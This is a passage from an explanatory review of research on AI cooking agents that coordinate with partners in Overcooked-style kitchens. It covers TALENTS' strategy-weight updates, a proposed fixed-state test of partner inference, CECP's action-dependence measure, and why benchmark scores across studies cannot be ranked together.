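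Training with generated partners can improve an agent's scores with people. In a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish, an agent trained with an MEP population scored 64. Adding GAMMA's generated partners raised the score to 88. One participant thought a GAMMA agent had learned from them to leave onions on the counter. That may be true, but passing onions over the counter saves time in that type of kitchen with any partner, so the agent could have done it without learning from the participant.

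TALENTS estimates the style explicitly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes how it sorts the styles into $K$ clusters and trains an agent to respond to each one. During play, every cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$ and predicts the partner's next action. After the partner does $b$, the agent updates the weights in two stages:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c(b)^{\eta}}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\, p_{c'}(b)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

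The agent then plays the response to the cluster with the largest weight. With $\eta = 1$, the first stage is Bayes' rule. The second stage takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it evenly across the clusters, so that none is ruled out.

For example, with five clusters and $\alpha = 0.05$, no weight can fall below 0.01. If the partner changes style, and each of its actions is now three times as likely under the new style as under any other, the new style has the largest weight after about four steps. With Bayes' rule alone, an agent that had seen 100 steps of equally strong evidence for the old style would need about 100 more to favor the new one.

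In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly more than GAMMA and than an agent trained to do well against the whole population without estimating style. The results with trained partners are more mixed, and they show how hard it is to attribute a score to partner inference. In the Ring kitchen, when both agents had learned from a population with varied preferences, TALENTS averaged 648 and the agent without style estimates averaged 640. When they had learned from an FCP population, the averages were 596 and 289. In Forced Coordination, the agent without style estimates did best with all three populations tested. Training with well-chosen partners can apparently provide much of the benefit of identifying the partner during play.

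### The same kitchen after two histories

The next job in a kitchen is obvious most of the time, so an agent that reads its partner will usually do the same thing as one that doesn't. A decisive test needs a situation in which the two would act differently.

Suppose soup is nearly ready, both cooks have empty hands, and the partner stands midway between the onions and the plates. In one game, the partner has fetched the plate for each of the last five soups. In another, it has fetched only onions and left the plates to the agent. The kitchen is the same in both games at this moment, including the direction the partner is facing, which could otherwise hint at where it is going. The agent should fetch an onion in the first game and a plate in the second.

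An agent that uses only the current state has to treat the two games alike. If it fetches an onion with probability $p$, its average success rate is

$$\tfrac12\, p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. A success rate reliably above one half means that the agent is using something from the past.

The researchers would have to establish the best reply separately. If the partners are programs, they can restart the game from the shared state, try each skill with each partner, and record how many points the team goes on to score. Let $Q_1(s,a)$ and $Q_2(s,a)$ be the average results of skill $a$ with the two partners. The most that an agent can gain by knowing which partner it has is

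$$G(s) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_a Q_1(s,a) + \max_a Q_2(s,a)\Big] - \max_a \tfrac12\Big[Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\Big].$$

For example, an agent with the plate-fetching partner might score 60 points by fetching an onion and 50 by fetching a plate, while with the onion-fetching partner it might score 40 with an onion and 60 with a plate. An agent that knows its partner gets 60 in both cases. The best fixed choice is the plate, which averages 55, so $G$ is 5 points. If $G$ is close to zero at almost every moment in a kitchen, even perfect partner inference would barely change the score there.

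The agent could pass the test by repeating its own earlier actions, since it has probably been fetching onions in the first game and plates in the second. With a language model, the researchers can check this by deleting the partner's actions from the record and keeping the agent's. If the model's choices still differ between the two games, it didn't need the partner's behaviour to make them. The researchers could also include pairs of games with different partners but the same best reply, to check that the agent doesn't change its choice without a reason.

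The test would be fairly easy to run on a language model because the history is text. *NestRL* (2026) already provides a suitable format. Its language-model cook receives a summary of every earlier episode with the same partner, listing what both cooks picked up, chopped, plated and delivered, and when. The cook then predicts the partner's intention and plans which skills to use. A researcher could keep the current kitchen the same and replace one partner's summaries with another's. To get reliable probabilities, they could repeat each prompt 100 times, as Hayler and colleagues did from fixed states in their signalling game.

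For a recurrent network, the equivalent is to transplant the memory. Researchers would let the agent play with one partner, then place its memory in a copy of the agent that faces the shared state. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest such transplants for a related purpose, to see whether a memory from an earlier game helps the agent adapt when it meets the same partner again.

### Which published measures come close

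The closest is an analysis of CECP. Patrick Zhang and colleagues recorded 8,000 episodes with partners at early, middle and late stages of training. They picked out states that the agent had visited more than ten times with each kind of partner, leaving out the first ten steps of every episode. They then measured how much the agent's choice of action depended on the partner's stage:

$$I(s) = \frac13 \sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s, z)\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(a \mid s)\big).$$

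Here $z$ is the partner's stage, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ gives the agent's action probabilities in state $s$ with that kind of partner, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of those probabilities across kinds of partner. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with everyone. In a simpler case with two kinds of partner and two actions, an agent that chose the first action 80% of the time with one partner and 20% with the other would score 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

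In all five standard kitchens, the measured dependence of the agent's actions on its partner was clearly larger than when the researchers shuffled the partner labels. In one state from Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot contains two onions and the right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right-hand pot because it is closer. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the upper pot so that at least one soup starts to cook.

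This is good evidence that CECP responds to something in its history with a partner. But the researchers didn't control for the agent's own earlier moves, which also differ between partners and could affect what it does next. They also didn't test whether the changed action earned more points from that state. The partners differed in skill, so the result doesn't show that the agent distinguishes between equally skilled partners with different habits.

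| Measure | Same kitchen state? | Different partners? | How it judges the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CECP's actions (Patrick Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in skill | It doesn't |
| Partner swaps (TALENTS; Mon-Williams and colleagues) | No | Yes, within an episode | By later scores |
| Agreement with the partner's own teammate (Ni and colleagues) | No | Yes | By that teammate's action |
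| Belief-action gap (Goel and colleagues) | No | Yes | By a fixed table of matching roles |
| Written questions (Agashe and colleagues) | One state per question | No | By a hand-written answer |

The partner swaps are the most useful of the others because they connect adaptation to the score. The two versions of TALENTS in that test differed only in whether they could recover from an old estimate, so worse cooking is unlikely to explain why the version that couldn't recover scored lower. None of the tests in the table keeps the state fixed, varies the partner's history and checks for the best reply. The only one that keeps the state fixed and varies the partner used an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

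### Why the scores don't form a ranking

These agents' scores don't belong in one table, because a point means something different in almost every study. TALENTS plays a version with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery, in episodes six times the standard length, so its score of 842 in an open kitchen can't be compared directly with GPT-4-turbo's 260. Mu and colleagues count the steps needed to finish a task, so a lower number is better in their tables.

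The same method can get very different scores. A GAMMA agent scored 88 with people in 60-second games in Multi-strategy Counter, and another GAMMA agent averaged 574 with trained partners in the open kitchen used to test TALENTS. The game, the partners and the training data all differed.

An agent's name may also refer to different versions of a program. When Goel and colleagues tested ProAgent in the burrito kitchen, they kept its prompts, memory and prediction of the partner's intention, but replaced its description of the kitchen, its list of skills and its controller. The main experiments with the original ProAgent did not use intention prediction, so the two sets of results differ even in the feature most relevant here. Goel and colleagues' own comparison is still fair in that all the language-model agents used the same skills and controller, but those skills may suit some agents better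 than others.

Partners are the hardest part of the test to standardise. Liang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a model of human play can exploit a similar model used as its partner in the test, and so score higher than it would with real people. Testing with real people can narrow the gap between agents' scores, because people make up for a bad partner.

Dividing each score by the highest in its kitchen doesn't solve this, because a cook who ignores its partner may get 90% of the maximum in one kitchen and nothing in another. A better scale would use two reference agents in the same kitchen with the same partners. One ignores differences between partners, and the other knows the partner's strategy from the start. The share of the possible gain that an agent achieves is then

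$$\frac{J - J_{\text{ignore}}}{J_{\text{know}} - J_{\text{ignore}}}.$$

Wallace and colleagues' tests of ReCollab include rough versions of both references: an agent that always assumed the default partner and one that was told the partner's type. ReCollab achieves 53% of the possible gain from the first agent's score to the second's in Cramped Room and 71% in Coordination Ring. In Asymmetric Advantages, where ReCollab has its highest raw score (182), it gets −10%, meaning it scored below the agent that assumed the default partner. The lower reference is weak, because a single strategy trained for all five partner types would probably do better than one trained for the default type. A stronger lower reference would reduce the percentages.

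Another difficulty is that most silent cooking tests used language models that are now old. Goel and colleagues' burrito tests with GPT-5.2 are among the more recent. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but in signalling games without cooking. *DuoCook* (October 2026), a benchmark inspired by Overcooked, combines coordination with planning from images, so a model that understood its partner could still score low because it misread the picture of the kitchen.
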